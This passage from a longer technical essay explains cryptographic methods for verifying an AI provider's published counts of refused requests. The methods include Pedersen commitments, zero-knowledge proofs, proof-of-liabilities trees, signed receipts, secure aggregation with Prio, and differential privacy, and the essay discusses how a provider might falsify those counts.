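The provider can open a record only if it still has the disclosures, which contain the prompts and nonces. The nonces take up little space. At a million requests a day, eight 16-byte nonces per request come to 128 MB a day. Storing the prompts is the difficulty, because someone could leak them, steal them or demand them in court, and users expect the provider to erase what they delete.

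The copyright case made this conflict public. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the publishers' request was inappropriate and that the company was appealing.

Random inspection needs much less storage if the draw happens soon after the provider publishes the root. The provider can then set aside the 300 chosen refusals, plus any answers in the sample, and delete everything else on its normal schedule. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI told the court that it keeps conversations for 30 days even when they are marked for deletion, which should be long enough for a draw and an inspection. But if someone complains a year later about a request outside the sample, the provider will no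 longer have the prompt.

Some users will still want their conversations erased at once. If the provider erases them and the sample includes three of those records, the inspector has to count them as errors, which raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.0 to 2.6 per cent. But keeping the records may break the law. The GDPR makes an exception where another law requires a company to keep the data, so keeping records would be easier to justify for a legally required inspection than for a voluntary one.

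A provider could instead publish a list of deleted records before the draw and leave them out of the sample. It might then hide records by falsely claiming that users had deleted them. The inspector should therefore compare the deletion rates for refusals and answers, and question the provider if users seem to delete refusals far more often.

### What the inspector gets to read

On the example day, about 209 of the 300 sampled refusals would be for harmful requests, some with photographs attached. Reading this material day after day is distressing. Some of it, particularly images of child sexual abuse, may also be illegal for most people to possess, so only a body with legal authority could inspect that category in full.

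Removing names from records doesn't make them anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI cited this example against the Times in its court filing. People tell chatbots much more than they type into a search box, and a conversation about an illness, a small employer and a divorce could identify someone without containing a name.

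Heavy redaction can prevent the inspector from checking a request's category. If the provider blacks out the name in "put [name] in a bikini", the inspector can't tell whether the request was about a classmate or a cartoon character. SD-JWT could at least let the inspector see exactly where the gaps are and check that the provider hasn't altered the other words. The provider would commit to the prompt in short pieces, each with its own nonce, and open all but the most sensitive ones.

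For many refusals, it would be better to show the inspector the full prompt in a secure room, with no way to copy it. The publishers inspected OpenAI's training data under a similar arrangement, using laptops that OpenAI supplied in a room in San Francisco. In their motion, the publishers complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI's engineers later erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. An inspector of refusal records should therefore bring their own computer or have a third party run the room.

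## Totals checked by the people who are counted

An inspector has to read strangers' conversations to find wrong labels. Users know what they asked and whether the system answered, so they can check their own records without showing them to anyone. Cryptocurrency exchanges began using this kind of check in 2014 to prove how much they owed their customers.

### What an exchange owes

A Bitcoin exchange pools its customers' coins in a few large accounts and records each person's balance in a private database. Customers learned how risky this was in 2014, when the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed after losing over $450 million of their assets. To show that it is solvent, an exchange has to prove that it holds at least as many coins as it owes. Anyone can see its coins on Bitcoin's public ledger, but its *liabilities*, the total it owes customers, are calculated from private records, just as a refusal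 count is.

*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) describes the first cryptographic proof of liabilities, which the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed. His scheme is a Merkle tree with subtotals, much like the one Crosby and Wallach's design allows, but it adds up customers' balances instead of 1s and 0s. A Bitcoin exchange publishes the root and gives each customer the hashes and subtotals needed to trace their own balance up to it.

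In Maxwell's tree, each customer sees the exact balance of their neighbour, without the name, and everyone sees the total. If an exchange publishes a new tree every month, competitors can follow its business. The exchange Kraken cited privacy as a reason for using a trusted auditor instead.

### The flaw in the first tree

In Maxwell's tree, each parent's hash covers the sum of its two children's subtotals, but not the two subtotals separately. Suppose Alice has 5 coins and Bob, her neighbour in the tree, has 3, so their parent should show 8. A dishonest exchange can write 5 instead, tell Alice that her neighbour has 0, and tell Bob that his neighbour has 2. Both customers get a sum of 5 and calculate the same parent hash, so neither notices the 3 missing coins.

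The exchange can repeat this trick at every level, keeping only the larger of the two subtotals. The provider of a refusal log built this way could publish a count of 1 for all 11,500 refusals, and every user's check would still pass.

To fix this, *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) recommends hashing the two subtotals separately, as H(v₁ ‖ v₂ ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂) instead of H(v₁ + v₂ ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂). The exchange then has to show Alice and Bob the same two subtotals. The tree in the earlier section is safe because its hashes already cover each child's subtotal. But according to the paper, exchanges still used Maxwell's original version most in 2020.

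### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Dagher and colleagues replaced the visible balances with Pedersen commitments, which, as noted in the first section, hide their contents perfectly. Anyone can also add up the hidden numbers by multiplying the commitments together.

For a refusal log, the provider turns each outcome into a bit b, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. It picks a random nonce r and publishes:

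C = g^b · h^r

Here g and h are fixed public values in a system of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy, but working out the power from the result is infeasible. Multiplying two commitments adds both the bits and the nonces:

(g^b₁ · h^r₁) × (g^b₂ · h^r₂) = g^(b₁+b₂) · h^(r₁+r₂)

Take five requests, two of them refused. To keep the numbers small enough to check by hand, let g = 2 and h = 3, and replace every result with its remainder after division by 23:

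| Request | Outcome | b | r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answered | 0 | 5 | 3⁵ = 243, remainder 13 |
| 2 | refused | 1 | 2 | 2 × 3² = 18 |
| 3 | answered | 0 | 6 | 3⁶ = 729, remainder 16 |
| 4 | answered | 0 | 1 | 3¹ = 3 |
| 5 | refused | 1 | 3 | 2 × 3³ = 54, remainder 8 |

The provider publishes the five commitments. Anyone can multiply them to get 13 × 18 × 16 × 3 × 8 = 89,856, which leaves a remainder of 18. The provider then opens only this product by announcing that the count is 2 and the nonces add up to 17. The verifier calculates 2² × 3¹⁷, gets the same remainder, and accepts the count.

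The verifier can't tell which two requests the system refused. Request 2 has the commitment 18, which fits a refusal with the nonce 2. But 3⁹ also leaves a remainder of 18, so the commitment fits an answer with the nonce 9 equally well. Every Pedersen commitment has an opening for each outcome, so no amount of computing power can reveal which outcome is the right one.

A provider that found the 9 could cheat by opening a refusal as an answer. Finding it is quick with numbers this small but infeasible with the 256-bit numbers that real systems use, unless the provider already knows which power of h equals g. Dagher and colleagues therefore calculate h by hashing the word "Provisions", so nobody could have chosen an h with a known relationship to g.

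### Proving that each number is 0 or 1

Opening only the product gives the provider a new way to cheat. It could put −1,500 in one commitment, and the product for the example day would open as 10,000 refusals instead of 11,500. An exchange could do the same by inventing a customer with a negative balance. So each of the provider's commitments needs a short zero-knowledge proof that it contains 0 or 1.

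If the bit is 0, then C = h^r. If it is 1, then C/g = h^r. The provider has to prove that it knows an r that fits one of these equations, without revealing which. To prove a single equation, D = h^r, it would do the following:

1. The provider picks a random u and sends a = h^u.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c, the *challenge*.
3. The provider sends s = u + c·r.
4. The verifier checks that h^s = a · D^c.

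A provider that doesn't know *r* can fake this only if it knows the challenge before it sends *a*. It can then choose *s* first and work backwards from step 4 to find an *a* that fits.

The combined proof uses this loophole. The provider runs the steps for both equations at once, and the two challenges must add up to the verifier's c, so the provider can choose one challenge in advance but not both. If the bit is 1, the provider fakes the proof for 0 and gives an honest proof for 1. The verifier sees two valid proofs and can't tell which is fake. If the commitment contains −1,500, the provider would have to fake both proofs, and it can't. In practice, the provider calculates c by hashing its first messages, so no verifier needs to be online.

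Each finished proof has four numbers. At 256 bits per number, a proof and its commitment take 161 bytes, so the example day's million requests need about 161 MB. Anyone can download this data, check every proof, multiply the commitments and confirm that the total is 11,500 refusals. In a plain tree, people have to check the subtotals by sampling, and each sample reveals something about neighbouring records. Counts by category would need another bit for each category, with its own proof.

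Balances take more work to prove than refusals because Dagher and colleagues split each balance into 51 bits and prove each bit separately. For 2 million customers, their prototype took a few hours on one server and produced just under 20 GB of data. The example day has about 1 per cent as many bits, so even this 2015 software could probably process it in a few minutes.

### How customers find their own entries

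In Provisions, the exchange publishes a list with one entry per customer. Each customer logs in, receives their nonces, finds their entry and confirms that it contains the right balance. The calculation takes less than 10 milliseconds. An outside auditor can check the proofs for the whole list, so customers don't have to.

The exchange could still point two customers with the same balance to a single entry and count it once. Dagher and colleagues call this a *clash attack*. It helps an exchange little because few customers have exactly the same balance. But every refusal has the value 1, so an AI provider could show the same entry to all 11,500 users it refused.

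To prevent this, each entry in Provisions also contains a hash commitment to the customer's username. One user can have several refusals, so a refusal log would need something unique to each request, such as the account number followed by a serial number.

### Later versions

Chalkias and colleagues describe a tree that contains Pedersen commitments instead of visible subtotals. Each customer downloads only the path from their entry to the root. Newer proofs called Bulletproofs could also make the data hundreds of times smaller than in Provisions.

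Their design orders customers with a verifiable random function so that an exchange can't put the people who usually check next to each other and leave large parts of the tree unexamined. It also adds dummy entries with a balance of zero to hide the number of customers. In a refusal log, dummy zeros wouldn't change the count, but they would make the refusal rate look lower, so the provider would also have to prove how many dummies it added.

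The exchange Binance added zk-SNARKs, the compact proofs from the first section, to its Merkle tree on 10 February 2023. The security company Hacken reported in *Binance PoS tech assesment* (2023) that the change prevented fake accounts with negative balances, but Hacken also found a critical vulnerability in the new system. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the data follows the rules in the proof software, so outsiders need to examine those rules as well as the proofs.

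OtterSec's *PoRv2* is an open-source system that combines many small proofs about sums and non-negative balances into one proof. In OtterSec's simplified explanation, each record in the tree is a plain hash of a customer's number and balances. A refusal log would need to include a nonce in each of these hashes, as with prompt hashes.

*SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a recent design for exchanges with up to about 268 million users, focuses on the customer's side of the check. It warns that people are less likely to check if doing so is difficult, and that a wait of more than a few seconds could put them off.

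### A receipt for every request

An AI provider could send a signed receipt with every response, whether it answered or refused the request. The receipt would contain the request's identifier, its outcome, the commitment and the nonce. At the end of each day, the provider would publish the full list of commitments, and the user's software would look for the commitments from its receipts.

Signed receipts would settle disputes that exchanges find hard to resolve. Dagher and colleagues acknowledge that if a customer says their balance is wrong, neither side can prove its case, because the exchange can change a balance without the customer's signature and a customer with a grudge can lie. Chalkias and colleagues suggest that both sides sign every transaction, but they think the company's signature alone would be enough for simpler events such as votes. It should also be enough for refusals.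 If a request is missing from the published list, the user can show a regulator the signed receipt, which the user couldn't have forged, without revealing the prompt.

Chalkias and colleagues recommend sending such records to the user's email address or phone, because a company could delete them from its own website. A provider could also avoid leaving evidence by withholding receipts for the requests it plans to omit, so the user's software should warn the user as soon as a response arrives without one.

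Only a small share of users need to check. If each omitted request has a probability p of being checked, independently of the others, the chance that someone notices at least one of F omissions is:

1 − (1 − p)^F

For 100 omitted requests and a 1 per cent chance of checking each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The chance rises quickly with either number:

| Requests omitted | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 5% checked |
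|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula overstates the chance of detection if the omitted requests come from only a few people. If one user sent all 100 and has a 1 per cent chance of checking their receipts, the chance of detection is 1 per cent, not 63 per cent.

### Who would not check

Dagher and colleagues expect the exchange customers with the largest balances to check most often, which helps because those are the balances a dishonest exchange would most like to leave out.

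In a refusal log, the requests a provider most wants to hide come from users who would rather keep quiet. A receipt for a refused request is evidence against the user, who may delete it. Automated accounts that send thousands of harmful prompts will also discard their receipts unless they are programmed to keep them.

Suppose the provider omits 1,500 harmful requests that it answered. If their senders checked 0.1 per cent of them, the chance of detecting the omission would be 78 per cent. But if 1,350 came from people who never check, and the senders of the other 150 checked 0.1 per cent of theirs, the chance would fall to 14 per cent.

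The provider can also learn who checks. Chalkias and colleagues warn that an exchange could track which customers request their proofs, then leave out those who never do. They suggest *private information retrieval*, which lets someone download one item from a database without revealing which one. For a refusal log, the user's software can simply download the entire list, preferably from a copy hosted by someone other than the provider, because a day's million commitments take up only 33 MB without the proofs.

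Automatic checking would help most. Businesses that use an AI system through their own software could check every receipt with little effort, and a browser extension could do the same for individuals. The checking software shouldn't come from the provider, since a dishonest provider could write a program that always reports success.

### A count that can be false in either direction

Chalkias and colleagues designed their system for companies that have no reason to exaggerate their totals. An exchange that invents customers, for example, only appears to owe more. They also suggest using the system to count users' complaints about offensive posts, where the person or company responsible would want to hide complaints rather than add them.

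AI providers don't fit this description, because they may gain from a false count in either direction. Users' checks work much better against some kinds of falsehood than others:

| What the provider does | Refusal count | Who could notice | Would they check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits refusals, or records them as answers | Falls | Users it refused | Some would, particularly if the refusal annoyed them |
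| Omits harmful requests it answered | Stays the same | Users who got what they wanted | Rarely |
| Records harmful answers as refusals | Rises | Users who got what they wanted | Rarely |
| Adds invented refusals | Rises | Nobody | No real user is involved |

Zero-knowledge proofs don't help with the last row either, since an invented refusal contains a valid 1. Chalkias and colleagues say that systems for counting votes or complaints need separate protection against people who create many fake accounts. A refusal log would need the same protection against its own provider. An auditor could check that every account belongs to a real person or company, but this would make anonymous use much harder.

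An independent count of all requests, perhaps from network traffic, would make padding riskier. The provider would have to omit one real request for each one it invented, and the user who sent the real request might notice. In the first section's example, the provider made 1,500 such swaps. If the omitted requests came from ordinary users who checked 1 per cent of their receipts, the provider would almost certainly get caught. The provider would do better to omit abusers' requests, since those are the answered requests it has most reason to hide anyway.

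### Finding yourself in a log of secret requests

Receipts are useful only if people keep them. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called VAMS that lets people find their own entries without a receipt. One intended use is with records of police requests to telephone companies for customer information.

The police and the telephone company each have a private identifier for the customer, and the customer knows both. They encrypt the two identifiers together with a counter, and use the result to label each entry in the log. The customer can calculate the labels for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and look each one up until there are no more entries. To anyone else, the labels look random and unrelated. Only the customer and the auditors can decrypt the contents of each entry.

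An AI provider could do the same with an account number and a secret shared with the user. The user could then find all their entries, including any the provider had invented in their name. But a missing entry wouldn't prove that the user had sent the request, so signed receipts would still be useful.

Hicks and colleagues built two prototypes and tested them on small cloud servers. One used the blockchain system Hyperledger Fabric and handled 40 requests a second. The other used Trillian, Google's software for Merkle tree logs, and handled 102. British authorities make about 750,000 requests for communications data a year, so either would be fast enough for them. Both could also handle the example provider's average of about 23 records a second, although a large AI company would need much more capacity.

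### Checking statistics with three ballots

VAMS also lets the public check statistics about the log without seeing the original records. For simple totals, the auditor separates each record into individual answers and publishes them with tags that the user can recognise. Anyone can add up the answers, and users can check that theirs are correct.

The tags need more protection than the paper provides. Each tag is a hash of a number and the entry's label in the log, so anyone who can see the labels could calculate the tags and put each record's answers back together. The auditor should add a secret to each hash, one that only the auditor and the user can calculate.

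Statistics about combinations of answers, such as how many image requests the system refused, need a different method. Hicks and colleagues adapt ThreeBallot, a voting system by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest in which each voter fills in three ballots. The auditor turns each record into three *shares*. For every question, two shares give the true answer and one gives the opposite, in random order. A refused request for text might become:

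| Share | Refused? | Image request? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes |

Someone who sees only one of these shares can't be sure of either answer, but the totals are easy to recover. With N requests and R refusals, each refusal adds two "yes" answers to the first question and every other request adds one, so the total is 2R + (N − R) = N + R. On the example day it would be 1,011,500, and subtracting the 1,000,000 requests gives exactly 11,500 refusals.

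The more general version, MultiBallot, uses any odd number of shares. More shares protect privacy better but make the statistics less accurate. Hicks and colleagues calculated how many questions a record can include while keeping an attacker's chance of reconstructing it below 0.01 per cent. With 10,000 people and three shares each, the limit is 14 questions if the attacker knows one of a person's shares and 6 if the attacker knows two.

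Counts of combinations are estimates, because they depend on how the true and false answers happen to line up. In tests on synthetic data with a million records, the error fell below 2 per cent for combinations that appeared in about 11 per cent of the records. Rarer combinations had larger errors.

This is a serious limitation for refusals, since most categories are rare. With three shares and a million records, the random order gives the count of any two-answer combination a 95 per cent margin of error of about plus or minus 2,800. That is acceptable for a combination that appears 110,000 times, but it makes the count useless for a category with 230 refusals. The auditor can get an exact count by making "refused for self-harm" a single question, but it has to choose such questions before it publishes the data.

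Like the system by Frankle and colleagues, VAMS relies on the police and the telephone company not colluding to keep requests out of the log. An AI provider's log has no such second party.

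## Joint totals from secret records, and what a total reveals

In the United States, a judge, a law enforcement agency and a technology company each handle part of electronic surveillance, so each has its own records. Frankle and colleagues use these records to check the parties against one another and to publish national totals without collecting the figures in one office. An AI provider already holds all its own refusal records, so these methods are useful for refusals mainly when several companies add up their counts or when users count the refusals they received.

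### Sealed orders on a public ledger

To get someone's data from a company, an agency asks a judge for an order and, if the judge signs it, takes it to the company. Courts often seal these orders for a time so that the target doesn't find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts frequently forget to unseal them. He proposed giving each order a public cover sheet with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

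Frankle and colleagues replace the cover sheet with a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date its seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that the order covered all of it.

When a seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. An agency that forges an order can't produce the proof in step 2, because no judge has posted a matching commitment. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

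The agency can make its proof more or less specific. If it proves that its request names the same email address as one particular order, the public learns which judge approved the request and when. It can instead prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without revealing which. The vaguer proof is no longer, but checking it takes more work:

| | One named order | One of 100 orders | One of 1,000 orders |
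|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the proof | 287 bytes | 287 bytes | 287 bytes |
| Size of the key for checking it | 20.8 KB | 1.0 MB | 10.2 MB |
| Longest time to check it | a few milliseconds | 40 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |

Making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes on a computer with 16 processor cores. The agency also needs a key of up to several hundred megabytes. Whoever generates this key could keep the random numbers used to make it and use them to prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues therefore want several courts and other public bodies to generate it together, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its share of the random numbers.

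A provider could use the vaguer proof to show that each outcome in its log belongs to one of the last 1,000 requests, without revealing which request it refused. But the proof allows two outcomes to match the same request, so a provider could count one refusal twice. To prevent this, each outcome would need a one-time code calculated from its request, so a repeated code would expose the duplicate.

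The proofs are also slow for this purpose. A surveillance order takes hours or days to process, so a proof that adds a couple of minutes is acceptable. At two minutes each, proofs for the example day's 1,000,000 outcomes would keep about 1,400 such computers busy all day. Newer software would reduce this, but the previous section's proofs for single bits take much less computation.

Frankle and colleagues admit that technology alone can't make the ledger match real events. If an agency and a company agree to post nothing to it, the last safeguard is a judge, who should check the ledger before accepting the data as evidence. An AI provider's unlogged answers would rarely get such a check.

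### Adding up figures that nobody shares

There are about 900 federal judges, and each knows only their own surveillance orders. If they sent their figures to a central office, its staff would see how much surveillance each court approves. *Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without learning anything about each other's data beyond that result.

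The main tool for computing a total is *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking pieces called *shares*. Anyone with all the shares can add them to recover the number, but any smaller set reveals nothing about it.

Suppose three AI providers want to know how many requests they refused in total. Three independent organisations each run a server, and every provider splits its count into three shares and sends one to each server. Everyone keeps only the last five digits of any sum, so 211,500 becomes 11,500.

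| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (last five digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 62,140 | 81,905 | 67,455 | 11,500 |
| Provider B | 35,018 | 90,377 | 78,805 | 4,200 |
| Provider C | 88,662 | 7,241 | 31,397 | 27,300 |
| Server's total | 85,820 | 79,523 | 77,657 | 43,000 |

Provider A picks its first two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only the sum. The three sums add up to 43,000, the total for all three providers.

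Suppose that servers 1 and 2 secretly pool their shares from Provider A. These add up to 44,045, but the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99,999. Each possibility is equally likely and gives a different count, so the two servers learn nothing about Provider A's count. One honest server is therefore enough to protect every provider.

In the design for the courts, each judge splits their figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts, whose servers calculate the total. The judge can then go offline. If the judges calculated the total among themselves, one unreliable connection could stall the calculation, and the work would grow with the square of the number of judges.

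In tests, the direct method took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges, while the twelve servers took less than 20 seconds for 1,000. The servers' time excludes sending the shares, and Frankle and colleagues simulated all the parties on one computer with random data, so real courts would need longer. The extra time hardly matters for a report published once or twice a year.

The servers can also compute results such as the number of judges who ordered data from Google more than ten times. Comparing secret numbers with a limit takes several rounds of messages, so these calculations are much slower. In the test, twelve servers handled nearly 250 judges in about the time the direct method needed for 35, and the largest runs took tens of minutes.

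### An industry total for refusals

AI companies could use the same method to publish an industry-wide refusal count while keeping their own figures secret. For example, a government might want to know whether requests for help with biological weapons are rising, and companies unwilling to publish their own figures might still contribute to a joint one.

With only three companies, though, any two can work together to find the third's count. Providers B and C can subtract their own 4,200 and 27,300 from 43,000 to get Provider A's 11,500. If one company handles most of the traffic, the total also gives everyone a close estimate of that company's count. A joint total protects individual counts better with a few dozen companies of similar size than with the handful that dominate the market.

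The companies' inputs need checking too. Frankle and colleagues trust judges to enter correct figures, but nobody should extend that trust to AI companies. The Pedersen commitments from the previous section make it possible to check the companies' figures. Each company multiplies its day's commitments to get a single commitment to its count. It then splits the count and the matching nonce into shares, without opening the commitment. The servers publish the total count and the total nonce, and anyone can check that these open the product of all the companies' commitments. The check fails if a company has submitted a false figure or a server has changed the total.

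Even a correct industry total would not show which company was responsible for a change. If Grok had stopped refusing harmful image requests in December 2025 while other companies' refusals rose, the total might have stayed the same.

A single provider doesn't need secret sharing to count its refusals, because it can add up its own log. An exception would be a model that many companies run on their own computers. Its developer might want a total without seeing any customer's figures.

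### Counting refusals on users' devices

Users' devices could also supply a total. Software on each device would record whether the AI system refused a request, and servers would add up the results without learning whose requests were refused. This count would exclude any refusals the provider invented, since no real user received them. None of the methods in earlier sections can reliably detect invented refusals.

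*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a suitable system. For each request, the device splits a number, 1 for a refusal or 0 for anything else, into shares and sends one to each server. The servers then add up their columns as before. But a server can't tell a share of 1 from a share of 5,000, so a single dishonest user could ruin the total. The device therefore also has to prove that its number, x, is 0 or 1.

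Prio's proof uses the fact that only 0 and 1 satisfy x(x − 1) = 0. The servers can add shares on their own, but they can't multiply them without exchanging messages. The device does the multiplication for them, using three polynomials:

- f is a straight line with a random value at 0 and the value x at 1.
- g is a straight line with a random value at 0 and the value x − 1 at 1.
- h = f × g is a quadratic, so its value at 1 is x(x − 1).

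The device sends the servers shares of the two random values and of h. The servers already have shares of x, so they can now work out their shares of f and g. They first check that h(1) = 0. Then they pick a random point that the device couldn't have predicted and check that f × g equals h there. Both checks use shares, so no server sees x.

Suppose a dishonest device sends x = 5. The true product at 1 is 5 × 4 = 20, but the device has to send an h that is 0 at 1. Its h therefore differs from f × g, and two different quadratics agree at two points at most. If the servers choose from 2⁶⁴ points, the device has almost no chance of passing.

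Prio is much faster than conventional zero-knowledge proofs. In a test with five servers around the world, it handled data 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using conventional proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey with 434 true-or-false questions, a device took 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers, and the servers took less than 2 milliseconds to process them.

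### From Firefox to an internet standard

Mozilla tried Prio in its Firefox browser to find out which tracking cookies the browser was blocking. The list covered about 2,500 websites, and a user's answers would have revealed part of their browsing history. Corrigan-Gibbs's *Privacy-preserving Firefox telemetry with Prio* describes a pilot that began in November 2018 in Nightly, the test version of Firefox. Mozilla expected to process about 200 million submissions a day.

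During the pilot, Mozilla ran all the servers itself, so it could have recombined the shares. Finding an independent organisation for the second server was harder than writing the software. Mozilla later worked with the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit that has also run the second server for a public health project by the US National Institutes of Health, Apple and Google. Rathee, Zhang and colleagues list these deployments in *Private Analytics via Streaming, Sketching, and Silently Verifiable Proofs* and say that any organisation can request the service from ISRG. Mozilla's *Data Collection* guidance still lists Prio among its privacy techniques, and Debian's copy of the source code for Firefox 147 includes software for it.

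The IETF is turning this approach into a standard. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, specify how devices and two servers exchange the data. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, specify the cryptography, including an improved version called Prio3. Both are still drafts, but the first, unlike the proposals by Kamimura and Sabey, is the official work of an IETF group. The group has reached consensus on it but still expects a revision.

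A count by category would need a list of numbers from each device, and the servers have to exchange messages to check every list. In a test by Rathee and colleagues with 100,000 devices and 1,024 numbers from each, these messages came to 415 MB per server with Prio3. Their system, Whisper, checks many proofs together and reduced the total to 0.2 MB per server, but each device had to upload about 10 per cent more.

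### What the users' count could catch

Suppose people who sent 10,000 of the example day's 1,000,000 requests have installed independent counting software. If the system refused those requests at the average rate, the servers would count about 115 refusals, or 1.15 per cent. With random variation, the measured rate should usually fall between 0.94 and 1.36 per cent.

If the provider padded its log with 3,500 invented refusals, its published figures would be 15,000 refusals out of 1,003,500 requests, or 1.49 per cent, which is outside the range. It would then have to explain why it refuses other people so much more often than the users who are counting.

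A gap between the two rates could have an innocent explanation. People who want forbidden material probably wouldn't install such software, so the rate among those who do might always be lower than the provider's. A sudden jump in the provider's rate with no change on users' devices would be better evidence than a steady gap.

The software also has to send its reports without revealing which users were refused. If it reported only refusals, a server could learn that someone had been refused when a report arrived from their internet address. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest sending reports at regular intervals, whatever their content, and passing them through a proxy that removes the address.

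### Fake users

The proof attached to each report shows only that the number is 0 or 1, so a device can still send the wrong one. Each false report changes the total by only 1, but a provider can create many fake users to send them, which is called a *Sybil attack*.

In the example, the provider only has to add 35 false reports of refusals to the 10,000 real reports to raise the users' reported refusal rate from 1.15 to 1.49 per cent. The users' count would then match the padded log.

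Geoghegan and colleagues recommend checking users' identities and limiting how many reports each user can send. A device could attach an anonymous token showing that it belongs to a genuine user. For most AI systems, the provider is the obvious issuer because it knows its customers, but it is also the most likely attacker. A phone manufacturer or another independent body would have to issue the tokens instead, and even then the provider could get some by buying phones.

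The provider must not run either server. Users' privacy is safe if at least one of the two is honest, but the total is correct only if both are. Either server can change the total by leaving out reports or publishing a false sum, and the other may not detect this.

### How an exact total can reveal one refusal

None of these methods stops the total itself from revealing something. Suppose a provider publishes a refusal count of 11,500, and then a customer deletes their account. The provider removes the customer's records and publishes a corrected count of 11,499. Anyone who knows about the deletion now knows that the system refused one of that customer's requests.

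The same problem arises if the provider publishes one count for all its customers and another for all except one business. Small categories are even riskier, as in the earlier example of a business whose log held only one refusal for self-harm in a month.

Servers usually withhold a total based on too few reports, but an attacker can use fake users to get around this rule. If the minimum is 1,000 reports, the attacker can submit 999 zeros and wait for one real report. A total of 1 then means the real user was refused.

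Barnes and colleagues point out that secure computation and protection of the result solve different problems. Secure computation hides the individual records from the people who add them up, while protecting the result limits what everyone else can work out from the total.

### Adding noise to a count

The usual way to protect a total is *differential privacy*, which adds a small random number, called *noise*, before publication. Take two logs, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra request. A publication method M has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any set S of possible results:

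Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, so adding or removing one request can't make any result much more or less likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. This protection holds even against someone who knows every other record in the log.

The amount of noise depends on how much one request can change the result. For a refusal count, this is at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest the *two-sided geometric distribution*, which produces whole numbers. The probability that the noise equals k is:

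(1 − α) / (1 + α) × α^|k|, where α = e^(−ε)

With ε = 0.5, the noise is 0 about 24 per cent of the time, +1 about 15 per cent and +2 about 9 per cent. Each negative value is as likely as its positive counterpart.

Suppose the provider publishes 11,501. The noise was +1 if the true count is 11,500, and +2 if it is 11,499. Noise of +1 is only 1.65 times as likely as +2, so the published total is weak evidence about the customer who left. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the system had refused the customer could raise that to at most 62 per cent.

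Such noise makes almost no difference to a large count, but it can make a small one useless:

| ε | Noise, at least 95% of the time | Published count if the truth is 11,500 | Published count if the truth is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | within 30 | 11,470 to 11,530 | −27 to 33 |
| 0.5 | within 6 | 11,494 to 11,506 | −3 to 9 |
| 1 | within 3 | 11,497 to 11,503 | 0 to 6 |

For a category with about three refusals a day, the provider should publish a monthly count instead of a daily one. With ε = 0.5, the monthly count would be about 90, plus or minus 6.

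### How the protection wears out

The noise described so far protects a single refused request, not all of a person's refused requests. If a user can have up to 20 refused requests in a day, hiding all of them takes 20 times as much noise, or about plus or minus 120 with ε = 0.5. This is still 1 per cent of the example day's count.

The protection also weakens over time, because the values of ε add up. If the system refuses the same user once a day for 30 days, and each day's count has ε = 0.5, the combined value is 15. The factor e^ε is then over 3 million, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

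A provider must also draw the noise for each count only once and give everyone the same result. If it added fresh noise each time, a person who asked 100 times could average the answers and would usually get the exact number.

The accuracy of the total also depends on where the noise is added. In *randomised response*, an older method that Apple and Google have used, each device sometimes reports the opposite of the truth. This protects users even if they don't trust any server, but the errors build up. With a million requests and ε = 0.5, each device would flip about 38 per cent of its answers, and the estimated refusal count would have a margin of error of about 3,900, compared with 6 if noise were added once to the total.

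With two servers, each can add its own noise, so one dishonest server can't remove all the protection. If both are honest, the margin grows only from about 6 to 8.

### Proving that the noise is honest

A dishonest provider could use the noise to excuse a false count. For example, it could publish 12,500 and blame the extra 1,000 on chance. Noise that large is practically impossible with ε = 0.5, but a verifier who can't see the true count can't tell how much noise was added.

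The provider could give a zero-knowledge proof that the noise lies between, say, −20 and 20. That range is narrow enough for a count of 11,500, but not for a category with three refusals a day. The provider could choose noise of −3 every day for a year and publish zero each time, hiding more than 1,000 refusals. No single day would look suspicious, because randomly drawn noise is −3 or lower about one day in seven.

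So the provider has to prove that it drew the noise at random, without revealing the result. One way is to use coin tosses that the provider and a public source of randomness control together:

1. Along with its commitments for the day, the provider publishes commitments to 400 secret random bits, with a proof that each is 0 or 1.
2. A public randomness beacon then produces 400 bits of its own.
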